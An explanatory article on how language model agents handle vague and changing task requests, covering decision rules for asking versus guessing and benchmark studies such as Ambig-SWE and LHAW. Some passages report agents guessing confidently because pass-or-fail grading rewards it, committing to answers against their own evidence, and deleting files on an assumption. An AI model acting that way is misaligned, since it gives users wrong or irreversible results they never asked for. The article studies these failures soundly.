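# Language model agents facing underspecified and changing requirements

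## What underspecified and changing requirements are

A language model agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps, for example by editing files or running commands. People describe tasks to agents in ordinary language, and their descriptions are rarely complete. A task is underspecified when its description leaves out information needed to do it as the user intends. Requirements change when the user alters the request after work has begun. Software developers have always faced both problems. A developer with a vague ticket can ask whoever wrote it what they meant, and an agent can similarly ask the user or guess.

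Suppose a product manager asks an agent with access to the company's web application to "add export to the reports page." The manager has not said which file format the export should produce, who may use it, or what should happen when a report has several million rows. The agent could build a working feature under almost any set of answers, and the result would look finished. But if company policy lets only finance staff take customer data out of the system, an export button that every user can see is a data leak, even if it works.

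### Kinds of gap

Missing information is a needed fact or value that the description does not give at all. One example is the size limit in the export request. Above some number of rows, the export should run in the background instead of freezing the page, but that number can't be inferred from the manager's six-word request.

Ambiguity is wording that allows two or more reasonable readings leading to different results. "Export" might mean the filtered rows on the user's screen or the whole dataset. The agent can at least offer the manager a short list of readings to choose from. The line between ambiguity and missing information is not sharp. The file format counts as missing because the request never mentions one, but someone could also call "export" ambiguous between a spreadsheet and a PDF. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study of coding agents, uses "underspecificity"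 only when a request leaves out information that an expert would need to produce a successful solution. In the wider sense, an ambiguous request is underspecified too.

A contradiction is a pair of requirements that cannot both hold. Suppose the manager's ticket also contains the line "anyone who can view a report can export it", while a security document in the same repository restricts downloads to administrators. The agent lacks only a rule for which statement takes precedence. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, treat contradiction as a type of gap alongside missing information and ambiguity. One of their examples is a specification with one line in favour of preserving attribution in referral links, another in favour of stripping the links clean, and no order of precedence.

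A changed requirement differs from an underspecified one because the original request may have had nothing wrong with it. Suppose the agent builds an export to CSV, a plain-text table format, as the manager wanted on Monday. On Tuesday the manager writes that finance needs Excel files with one sheet per region. A question on Monday might have revealed this, but not if the manager had not yet spoken to finance. The agent now has to work out which parts of its finished work the new message affects. It should replace the file writer but keep the permission check, even though the new message does not mention the check.

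An agent can sometimes find information that a request leaves out. If three other pages of the application already export CSV through a shared piece of code, the agent can get the format from that code, and asking about it would waste the manager's time. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which audited a set of coding tasks, distinguishes reasonable ambiguity, which a reader of the nearby code and conventions can often resolve, from true underspecification. Whether the agent should ask therefore depends on what else it can find out, as well as on the text of the request.

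### Four abilities, and the habit of using them

Handling underspecified and changing requirements takes at least four abilities: noticing that something is missing, asking about it, inferring the answer without asking, and revising the work when the request changes. An agent can have any one of these without the others, though they are easy to confuse because a good colleague has all four.

An agent may notice a missing requirement without asking about it. For example, it may write in its working notes that the manager never said who may export, and then give everyone the export button. Another agent may start every job with the same few questions without noticing what the task leaves unspecified, and those questions may well miss the row limit. An agent can also infer a requirement correctly without noticing the gap or asking about it. One that always writes CSV will be right whenever the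 user wanted CSV, and a test of the finished export cannot distinguish that habit from a careful reading of the codebase. Elfeki and colleagues make the same complaint about ordinary coding tests, which give an agent that makes a lucky guess the same score as one that would have asked to be certain.

An agent can also get an answer and fail to use it, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues split work on an incomplete task into three parts and measure each separately: detecting the gap, asking a targeted question to get the missing detail, and using the answer. Being good at spotting gaps in a new request does little to help an agent revise its work when a requirement changes. The agent in the export example has to find every place where it assumed CSV, including the button label and its own tests, after a long stretch of work built on that assumption.

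A further distinction applies to all four, between ability, which is what a model can do when told to, and disposition, which is what it does unprompted. A model might write excellent clarifying questions (questions asking the user what the task requires) when instructed to ask, and never ask one otherwise. Vijayvargiya and colleagues designed their study to separate the two. In one experiment, the instructions require the agent to contact the user, which shows how well it asks questions and uses the replies. In another, contact is optional, and the experimenters record whether the agent chooses it under wording that ranges from a neutral mention to a warning that questions are critical to success. The distinction matters in practice because better instructions may be enough to fix a weak disposition, at least in principle, whereas an agent that cannot tell a complete request from an incomplete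 one will ask at the wrong moments however strongly its instructions encourage it. A low rate of asking is not a fault in itself, since every question takes the user's time.

### The parts of an experiment

Tests on tasks like these run the model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, instructions and context. Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI are commercial harnesses; SWE-agent is an academic one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. This matters more here than in most tests because the harness affects whether the model asks the user questions. Claude Code, for instance, includes a tool for doing so. A harness with no such tool, or with standing instructions to finish without interruption, will make any model look like one that never asks.

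Because real people are slow, expensive and inconsistent, most experiments use a simulated user, a language model or program that holds the full specification and answers the agent's questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues use a language model that may reply only from the complete task description and must otherwise say that it does not have the information. Elfeki and colleagues use a more restricted simulated user. It compares each question with a list of registered gaps and returns the stored answer if the question matches one, and otherwise gives a fixed reply that the question is irrelevant. The fixed replies make runs easy to compare. A weakness of both designs is that the simulated user is always available, never impatient, and never unsure of the requirements. Vijayvargiya and colleagues concede that theirs may be more cooperative than real users.

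An agent that fails a task with missing requirements may have failed for another reason, such as being unable to write the export code. Experimenters check this with a full-information condition, a comparison run in which the agent gets the complete specification at the start. If the agent builds the export correctly when it is given the format, the permissions and the row limit, but fails when it has to find them out, its trouble is with the missing requirements. Experimenters usually also run the agent with the incomplete request and nobody to ask, to see how well it does by guessing alone.

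Some studies plant several gaps in each task and count how many the agent asks about. A blocker is a planted gap that the agent cannot guess and must resolve for the task to succeed. Blocker recall is the share of blockers that the agent asks about, and question precision is the share of its questions that address a real gap. Suppose the export task has four blockers, and the agent asks five questions, two of which each address a different blocker. Its blocker recall is 2/4, or 50%, and its question precision is 2/5, or 40%. An agent can raise its recall by asking about everything, but its precision then falls sharply.

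Experimenters often report success as pass@3, the share of tasks solved in at least one of three independent runs. This measure can reward guessing. If a task depended on a single ambiguity with two equally likely readings, an agent that picked one at random in each run would have a 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%, chance of picking the right one at least once. Elfeki and colleagues therefore accept a blocker only if it has too many possible answers to search through or guess from.

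### SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified

Much of the research on gaps builds on a family of coding tests designed for another purpose. To create *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each change and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

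In each task, the agent receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and a copy of the project from before the fix. It must edit the code without seeing the tests that will be used to judge it. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others already pass and should still pass after the edit, to check that it hasn't broken anything else. The agent succeeds only if all the tests pass. The standard set-up includes no user, so the agent can't ask for clarification.

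The issues were not written to stand alone, however. OpenAI observed in its later audit that issues and pull requests often came out of long exchanges between a project's maintainers and contributors, and a benchmark that keeps only the opening message leaves out the rest of the conversation. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) gives an example from the machine learning library scikit-learn. A user reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether they were missing something. The hidden test required the repaired code to issue a deprecation warning in the exact wording the developers had settled on while discussing the fix. A human contributor would have learned of the warning from that discussion, but the issue doesn't mention it, so the agent had practically no chance of passing the test.

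OpenAI wanted to measure coding skill, so it rightly treated such tasks as defects. It recruited 93 developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and on how unfairly the tests treated valid solutions. OpenAI used the harshest of the three ratings and removed any task that got a 2 or 3 on either scale. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for underspecified descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. In total, the screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, which OpenAI admitted was probably too many. From the rest it assembled the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which was for a time the standard measure of coding agents. Anthropic similarly advises people who write such tests that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a task, and that everything the grader checks should be clear from the description.

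A score on SWE-bench Verified is therefore weak evidence of how an agent handles incomplete requests. The agent must still infer from the code where a fault lies and which conventions the project follows, but the reviewers removed, as far as they could, the cases that required information only the user had.

A few underspecified tasks remained in SWE-bench Verified, and they are no more informative. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from the web framework Django whose tests require a parameter named "edit_only", which the issue does not explicitly specify. OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 supplied it, and its written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's published release notes. A model can fill a gap this way only if the answer is already public, so it could not fill in the manager's row limit.

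### The dispute

The best-known measure of progress in agents has a similar limitation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon has doubled every six to seven months over the long run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as self-contained and well-specified, and according to the note, none of them involved a back-and-forth with a human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 2026, added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon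 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Open-ended tasks are not necessarily underspecified, because someone who asks for a new research idea may have no further requirement in mind for a question to uncover.

People disagree about whether this growth will make agents better at handling incomplete requests. Some expect it to, because a model that knows more about software and its users should make better guesses and notice sooner when a guess is dangerous. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), gives this view some indirect support. It rated tasks for "messiness" on 16 factors, such as limited resources and novelty. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, but, as a review on the blog emptysqua.re points out, they improved at a similar rate on messy and neat ones. Messiness is a loose proxy for underspecification, since a messy task can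 still be completely specified, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's headline should have been the results on the messiest half of the tasks. Others expect the handling of incomplete requests to lag unless training rewards asking, inferring intent or revising, because training that rewards only finishing fully specified tasks gives a model no reason to ask. Elfeki and colleagues take this position, describing the judgment of when to ask as an additional skill that capability alone does not produce. Vijayvargiya and colleagues likewise call for training that does not put task completion above all else.

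If the ability to handle missing information comes with general capability, each stronger generation of models should lose less when information is missing, compared with its own performance when given full information, even without training for this purpose. If the ability needs targeted training, that loss should persist as scores on fully specified tasks rise, and shrink once training rewards the missing behaviour directly. The answer may differ among the four abilities. Guessing a sensible file format draws on general knowledge, which larger models have more of, while stopping to ask the manager about permissions depends at least partly on disposition.

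## When asking pays, and what training on complete tasks rewards

Whether an agent should ask depends on how likely its guess is to be right, what a wrong guess would cost and what the question would cost. Let p be the probability that the agent's best reading of the request is the right one. Let R be the cost of putting things right if it isn't, and c the cost of a question, which includes the user's attention and any time the agent spends waiting. Guessing has an expected cost of (1 − p)R, while asking costs c whatever the answer turns out to be. Asking therefore pays when

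(1 − p)R > c

Suppose the agent in the export example thinks the manager probably wants CSV, with p = 0.7. Choosing the wrong format would mean four hours of rework (R), and asking would take a quarter of an hour (c). The expected loss from guessing is 0.3 × 4, or 1.2 hours, nearly five times as long as asking would take. Guessing and asking lose equal time on average when p = 1 − c/R, which here is about 0.94, so the agent should ask only if its confidence is below that level.

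R has to include harm as well as labour. An agent that is 95% sure every user may export customer data should still ask if a leak would do the company harm equivalent to 200 hours of work, because the expected loss is 0.05 × 200, or 10 hours. But an agent that can redo four hours of a developer's work in ten minutes has a much smaller R for anything it can undo, so it has reason to ask less often than a human colleague would. The rule also assumes that the manager knows the answer. If a reply has only an even chance of settling the matter, the benefit of asking about the format halves to 0.6 hours, which is still more than the quarter of an hour that asking takes.

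### Where the rule comes from

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this kind of reasoning to LookOut, a program that read the user's email in Microsoft Outlook and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, then acted, asked or did nothing, whichever had the highest expected utility. Acting is best if the user wants help and usually bad otherwise. Asking is less useful than acting when the user wants help, but less annoying when they don't.

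That produces two thresholds. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, acting scores 1 if the user wants the action and 0 if not, asking scores 0.8 if the user wants it and 0.6 if not, and doing nothing scores 0.2 if the user wants it and 1 if not. The program should then do nothing if the probability that the user wants the action is below 0.4, ask if it is between 0.4 and 0.75, and act if it is above 0.75. The thresholds change with the situation. Horvitz noted that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should then act only at a higher probability. For a coding agent the lower threshold matters less, since the user has already asked for something.

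Horvitz's program had only one question to consider, but an agent facing a vague request must choose among many. In *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, Rao and Daumé (2018) chose using the expected value of perfect information, a measure from decision theory of how much it is worth to learn a fact before deciding. They scored each candidate question by multiplying the probability of each possible answer by how useful the request would be with that answer added, then summing the results. In one of their examples, a person asks for help with environment variables on a forum for Ubuntu, an operating system. Asking which version of Ubuntu the person has is a good question. Asking for the make of their wifi card is a bad one, because no answer would help. Asking whether they run one exact build of the system is also bad, because the likely answer is "no", which would rule out only that build.

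This score ranks questions but doesn't determine whether any is worth asking. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds that test for language model agents. It takes the expected utility of the best action after an answer, then subtracts the expected utility of the best action now and a penalty for asking. The agent asks the question with the highest result and stops asking when no result is above zero. In the export example, acting now is worth −(1 − p)R and acting after a decisive answer is worth 0, so the difference is (1 − p)R, as in the simple rule.

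### How the value of an answer falls

R depends on how much work is based on the guess. With p at 0.7 and a question that takes 15 minutes, asking about the file format is worthwhile only if more than 50 minutes of work depends on it. Once the work is under way, an answer can save only the time that remains. If the agent has already done three of the four hours, the value of the question has dropped from 1.2 hours to 0.3. After another ten minutes the question is no longer worth asking, and the agent may as well finish and show the manager the result.

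In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this decline. They took 84 tasks with a piece missing and prevented the agent from asking for it. To measure the value of an answer separately from the agent's skill at asking, they delivered the missing piece as a user message at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the length of a typical fully informed run. On MCP-Atlas, a set of short tool-use tasks, agents that lacked the goal of the task had a pass@3 of 78% when the message came at the 10% mark, 50% at the 30% mark and 39% at the 70% mark. They scored 40% with no message and 80% with full information. When agents instead lacked an input, such as which data source to use, an early message helped less, but its value declined more slowly. Pass@3 fell from 46% at the 10% mark to 36% at the halfway point, against 33% with no message. Gulati and colleagues suggest that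 agents can partly make up for a missing input by exploring.

They also state in their abstract that an answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than no answer. Their results mostly don't support this. On SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set of code-repair tasks, agents that learned the goal at the 90% mark still had a 71% success rate, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. The main exception is missing inputs on MCP-Atlas, where the success rate was 25% with a message at the 90% mark and 33% with no message, but that comparison rests on only 28 task-model pairs. Late answers help less than early ones, but they still help on tasks where the agent has room to recover.

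### Exploring first, or stating an assumption

Asking at the start can also be a mistake, because the agent hasn't yet checked what it can find out on its own. Suppose a two-minute search finds the existing CSV exports and raises p from 0.7 to 0.98. The expected loss from guessing falls to about five minutes, so the expected total for searching and then guessing is about seven minutes, compared with fifteen for asking. Even if the search doesn't settle the matter, it may help the agent ask about the right thing.

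An agent can also start work without asking and tell the user what it has assumed. If it writes "I'm assuming CSV" when it starts and the manager reads this half an hour later, a wrong guess wastes half an hour instead of four hours. The expected loss is then nine minutes, and the manager has not had to stop to answer a question. This works only if somebody reads the note in time and the agent can undo what it has done. Horvitz made similar recommendations for LookOut, which opened a view of the whole week when it could not identify the day of a meeting, because a smaller step done correctly leaves the user with less to undo.

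Neither option is safe when the action is irreversible. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. It tells the assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask as appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that agents should also fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. The two instructions are compatible under the ask-or-guess rule, since side effects are a large part of R.

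### Ambiguity that a model cannot see

The ask-or-guess rule takes p as given, but the agent has to estimate it, and the estimate can cover only the readings the model has learned. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes world ambiguity, the set of valid answers a question allows, from model ambiguity, the part of that set that a particular model has learned and can give. For example, the answer to "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that has learned about both films has a reason to ask which one the user means. A model that has learned about only the later film has one answer and no sign that the question is ambiguous. It therefore sets p to 1, and the rule gives asking a value of zero however large R is.

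Tang and colleagues ask a model several times to list every plausible answer to a question, to find out which answers it has available. For each answer, the model rewrites the question so that only that answer fits. They then put the rewritten question to the same model repeatedly and keep the answer if the model reliably gives it. The model should abstain if no answers remain, give the answer if one remains, and ask for clarification if several do. Simply describing this policy in a prompt brought little consistent improvement over a general instruction to ask when necessary.

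Larger models covered more of the valid answers to 1,000 ambiguous questions, although even the strongest fell well short of covering them all. This supports the view that general capability helps, because a model that covers more readings of a question has more chances to detect the ambiguity. A model that detects ambiguity may still not ask about it. Tang and colleagues cite a study by Su and Cardie, which found that models often recognize an ambiguous question when asked about it directly, but simply answer it in ordinary use.

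The Jungle Book case fits ambiguity better than missing information. When information is missing, an agent can recognize that it needs a row limit, for example, without having a number in mind. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out readings a model can recognize but not answer. Those are often the gaps most worth asking about when an agent can consult a user.

### Several gaps at once

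Real requests often have more than one gap, and each additional gap makes an agent less likely to resolve them all. If an agent resolves each of four independent gaps with probability r, it resolves all four with probability r⁴. Elfeki and colleagues put three to five blockers in each of their tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a blocker recall of about 0.36 on their software tasks and 0.62 on their database tasks. With those values as r, an agent would resolve all four gaps about 2% and 15% of the time, respectively. An agent with an r of 0.9 would do so 66% of the time, and reaching 90% would take an r of about 0.97.

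These illustrations are not predictions of scores. Elfeki and colleagues made the blockers independent, in that resolving one doesn't reveal another, but an agent's successes can still cluster because all the gaps in some tasks are easy to see. With clustering, the agent resolves every blocker in a larger share of tasks than the average r would suggest.

Compounding also lowers the benefit of a single good question, so an agent that is only beginning to ask gains the least. Suppose an agent guesses each of four gaps correctly with probability 0.7 and gets credit only if all four are right. It succeeds 24% of the time. Asking about one gap raises this to 34%. Once it has settled three gaps, asking about the last raises its chance of success from 70% to 100%.

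### What the reward teaches

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. For coding tasks, the check is often a set of tests, as in SWE-bench.

When a task description is complete, asking a question can't improve the agent's chance of passing, because the agent already has everything it needs. Asking also uses up a step, so if the run has a step limit or the reward shrinks with time, an agent that asks will tend to score slightly worse than one that doesn't.

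If the row limit is removed from the description and the agent has nobody to ask, guessing gives it some chance of passing, while stopping to report that it needs the limit guarantees failure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this holds generally. If a grader awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know", abstaining is never the best policy, whatever the model believes about the answer, because any chance of a point is better than a certain zero. They note that such grading also gives no credit for requesting clarification. Nine of the ten popular evaluations they examined, including SWE-bench, use it as their main measure.

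Lucky guesses also shape what the model learns. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, illustrate this with an agent that lifts cups to find a hidden object. After two lifts, the object could be under either of two remaining cups. Half of the guesses at that point earn the full reward, and training reinforces everything the agent did in those runs, including the decision to stop looking. In their experiments with visual puzzles, training on the final answer alone left models less accurate on average than before. The puzzles involve no user, so the results are evidence about premature guessing in general, which includes guessing instead of asking.

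Training on complete tasks gives a model no reason to ask questions, and neither does training on incomplete tasks without a user to answer them. Elfeki and colleagues say that training on human preferences also fails to penalize an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem. This claim is less certain, because a person comparing two responses may well prefer a sensible question to a wrong guess.

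A different scoring rule would change the incentive. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each test, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. Answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the model's confidence exceeds t. In the export example, where the threshold is about 0.94, a wrong guess would lose 15 points. Ordinary pass-or-fail grading sets t to zero. Some researchers have gone further and trained models with rewards for good questions.

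### What might carry over from general training

By this argument, training on complete tasks doesn't reward asking, but models may still learn to ask well from other training. If the harness offers no way to ask, training on these tasks never tests whether the model asks when it should, and what the model does when it has a user depends on how its other training generalizes.

One candidate is calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, naturally produces a form of calibration. They reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. A calibrated model would have a sound estimate of p, at least for questions of fact, but it might not estimate one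 manager's preferences as well. The GPT-4 results also suggest that further training can make the estimate worse.

Models may also learn from text how people handle vague requests. Rao and Daumé extracted about 77,000 posts with clarifying questions and answers from just three help forums on Stack Exchange. Training on exchanges like these gives a model examples of people asking for a missing version number before attempting a fix.

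The best evidence for carry-over comes from Dong and colleagues, who used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash without further training. They had each model assign probabilities to what the user might want, predict the user's answers to possible questions, and revise its probabilities for each answer. An algorithm then applied the value-of-information rule. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendation and online shopping, the method equalled or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. The models evidently had much of the ability already. But the researchers set the penalty for asking a question and the value of success, and the algorithm decided when to ask, so the result is weak evidence about the models' own disposition to ask.

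Instructions alone may not close that gap. Sin and colleagues told their models to answer only once the evidence identified the answer, and had them list the remaining possibilities before each action. When the evidence was insufficient and a model had listed several possible answers, the untrained models still committed to one on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and the puzzles. The models' estimates of the remaining possibilities were often good enough to show that they should continue, but the models didn't act on them.

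If a new model were better at asking for clarification, that alone would not show that general capability was responsible. OpenAI's Model Spec calls for clarifying questions where assumptions matter. A developer that rewards a model for following such a policy is training the model to ask, even if most of its other training consists of complete tasks.

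## Experiments that remove information from a complete task

If training on complete tasks gives agents no reason to ask questions, they should tend to guess even when a user is available. To test this, an experimenter needs tasks that lack information the experimenter already knows. The easiest way to make such a task is to take a complete one with a known solution and delete part of its description or make that part vaguer. The agent then attempts the task with the full description, with the altered description and nobody to ask, and with the altered description and a simulated user to ask.

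Suppose an agent builds the export feature correctly in 80% of runs when the manager's ticket is complete, in 40% when the ticket omits the row limit and the permissions, and in 60% when the ticket omits them but the agent can ask about them. Researchers report such results in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is the share of full-information performance that the agent reaches when it can ask, which is 75% here (60/80). The other is the share of the lost performance that it recovers by asking, which is 50% (20 of 40 percentage points). An agent that never asked anything would score 50% on the first measure (40/80) and zero on the second.

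### Shortened bug reports

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues applied this design to all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a summary too abstract for a coding agent to solve, and it also simulated the user. The agents ran in OpenHands, an open-source harness. The six models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the study is still the clearest example of the method.

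In the main comparison, the instructions required the agent to ask questions, because the models otherwise asked none on most issues. All six models solved significantly more issues with questions than without, a relative increase of up to 74%, but still significantly fewer than with full information. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-information performance. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. Haiku 3.5 is much weaker at programming than Sonnet 3.5 but did about as well on this measure, so coding skill alone does not seem to determine how well a model uses answers.

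These percentages are shares of the full-information score, so they include the issues that each agent would have solved without asking. The comparison is also uneven, because the full-information agents and the simulated user both had each issue and the developers' discussion of it, but only the simulated user had a list of the files to change. An agent that asked questions could therefore get information that the "full" description lacked. Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the issues on which it obtained file locations and 38% of the others.

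In the detection test, where questions were optional, agents received complete or shortened issues at random. The neutral instruction was to ask if anything was unclear, the moderate one was to check carefully for missing details, and the strong one added a warning that success depended on having them. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of shortened issues on which the agent asked a question, and the second is the percentage of complete issues on which it asked needlessly.

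| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 / 8 | 58 / 10 | 82 / 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19 / 0 | 91 / 24 | 90 / 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3 / 0 | 10 / 2 | 34 / 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69 / 30 | 17 / 8 | 6 / 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 / 46 | 91 / 95 | 94 / 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

With strong encouragement to ask, Sonnet 4 correctly chose whether to ask 89% of the time, the best result in the study. Qwen 3 Coder, whose coding scores were close to Sonnet 4's, never asked under any wording, so it was right exactly half the time. Encouragement made Llama ask about nearly every task, including complete ones, and made DeepSeek ask less. Better instructions can apparently change how often a model asks without improving its judgment of when to ask. Only Sonnet 4 ended up asking more when information was missing and less when the task was complete.

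The detection test counted only questions asked in an agent's first three turns, which penalizes agents for investigating first, an otherwise good habit. The two Sonnet models read the code and then asked about what they could not find there, while Qwen and DeepSeek asked immediately, often about details they could have found in the code. When the instructions required questions, Sonnet 4 asked roughly four per issue and Qwen roughly six, yet the replies scored almost the same on a measure of how much they added to the original summary (0.171 for Sonnet 4 and 0.179 for Qwen).

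Agents did not always use the answers they received. When the simulated user told Qwen which file to change, Qwen often searched the code for it anyway, and it solved slightly fewer of those issues than of the others. Qwen was better at inferring missing details. On an issue about interpreting two-digit years, for example, it inferred the correct rule from its memory of internet standards, without asking.

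### A second agent to look for gaps

Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, tested whether an agent does better when it doesn't have to watch for missing information while it works. In their setup, one agent explores the repository and edits code, while a second reads the history of that work and judges whether information is missing. On shortened SWE-bench Verified issues, the pair solved 69.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, compared with 61.2% for a single agent doing both jobs.

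The blog post *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), which summarizes the paper's June revision, reports success rates of 54.8% with nobody to ask and 70.4% with full information for the other two conditions. The pair thus recovered 94% of the loss and the single agent 41%. The pair asked about three questions on each of the 69% of tasks where it asked any. It solved 76.9% of the remaining tasks, compared with 77.6% for an agent with nobody to ask, so staying silent on them barely affected its success rate. The pair asked most of its questions in the early and middle stages, while the single agent left 44% of its questions until late, when an answer usually helps less.

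The researchers did not retrain Sonnet 4.5, so it could already notice most of the gaps that mattered and ask about them, but the single agent did not make full use of that ability. This is good evidence that part of the problem is disposition, or at least attention, and that a harness can fix some of it.

With the scaffold, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 also reached 69.4%, but it asked questions on 87% of the tasks and averaged 8.7 questions. *CONTRA* (2026), which presents a competing method, reports that the Ask or Assume approach often misses necessary questions because it still relies on the model to decide whether to ask. In that comparison, which used a different set of coding tasks and four models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5, the newer method better balanced finding real gaps with avoiding needless questions.

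### Checking that the gap matters

Deleting words from a task does not always make it underspecified, because the agent may find the missing information in a file, or the shortened text may describe a different but complete task. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a procedure that checks for both possibilities and applied it to long workflow tasks.

A language model first splits the task description into pieces and labels each as a goal, constraint, input or piece of background context. It rates each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality (whether the task fails if the agent gets it wrong) and for guessability (whether the agent could recover it). The priority for removal is

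criticality × (1 − guessability)

An output filename scores 1 × (1 − 0), or 1, if the grader checks it and nobody could guess it. The name of an input file scores at most 0.5, because the agent might find the file by listing the folder. The model then deletes the chosen piece or replaces it with something vaguer. One spreadsheet task specified sky blue header cells, with an exact colour code. The altered versions either specified no colour or replaced it with "a specific shade of blue" or "an appropriate color".

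Next, agents attempt each altered task several times. Pu and colleagues call the gap outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if only some succeed, and benign if all succeed. When all the attempts fail in the same way, a model acting as judge checks whether they correctly answered the shortened request. For example, removing the age range from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a complete request for all users. The researchers discard cases like this because the removal has created a new task.

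They started with 13 tasks from TheAgentCompany, a set of office jobs in a simulated software company. Deleting one or two pieces of information at a time produced 233 altered versions, of which 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. Vague wording did more damage than deletion, producing 173 outcome-critical versions. This may be because agents confidently assume what a phrase like "the file" means, whereas they would ask about a missing detail. The finished benchmark uses only deletion and has 285 versions, with 85 from TheAgentCompany and 100 each from MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro.

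The check shows that the missing information matters to the agents that ran the trials, but another agent may not need it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 45% of the 31 SWE-Bench Pro versions labelled outcome-critical when it could not ask questions. GPT-5.2 solved none of them without asking, but solved 71% when it could ask. Sonnet may have inferred the missing requirements from the code, or remembered the public project.

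### What questions gained and what they cost

The five models had an average pass@3 of 96% on the original MCP-Atlas tasks. On the altered tasks, the average was 44% when they had nobody to ask and 73% when they could ask a simulated user, so access to the user recovered a little over half of the loss. The 96% is slightly inflated because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that three of the five models had already solved at least once.

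The gains on the other two sets were less even. No model gained more than about seven points on TheAgentCompany, where agents often fail for other reasons. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 rose from 69% to 91%, slightly above its score on the original tasks. Gemini 3 Flash never asked there, and Sonnet 4.5, which started higher at 79%, asked in only 11% of its runs and gained nothing.

To compare the models' efficiency, the researchers divided each model's gain by the number of questions it asked. On MCP-Atlas, Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions over 300 runs and gained 32 points, or 0.17 points per question. GPT-5.2 gained the same 32 points but asked more than twice as many questions, for 0.07 points per question. Because the measure ignores questions that a model should have asked but didn't, a model that rarely asks can still score well. The highest value, 0.24, was Gemini 3 Pro's on TheAgentCompany,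 where it asked questions in 18% of runs and gained less than five points.

Another experiment varied the description of the user's availability given to Sonnet 4.5. One added note described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, another a supervisor sitting with the agent and waiting to answer, and a third a user who was working on other things but was available. The gains are increases in the average share of each task's checkpoints that the agent passed, compared with having nobody to ask.

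| User | Questions in 300 runs | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 |
| Available colleague | 241 | 23.8 |
| Waiting supervisor | 266 | 25.6 |

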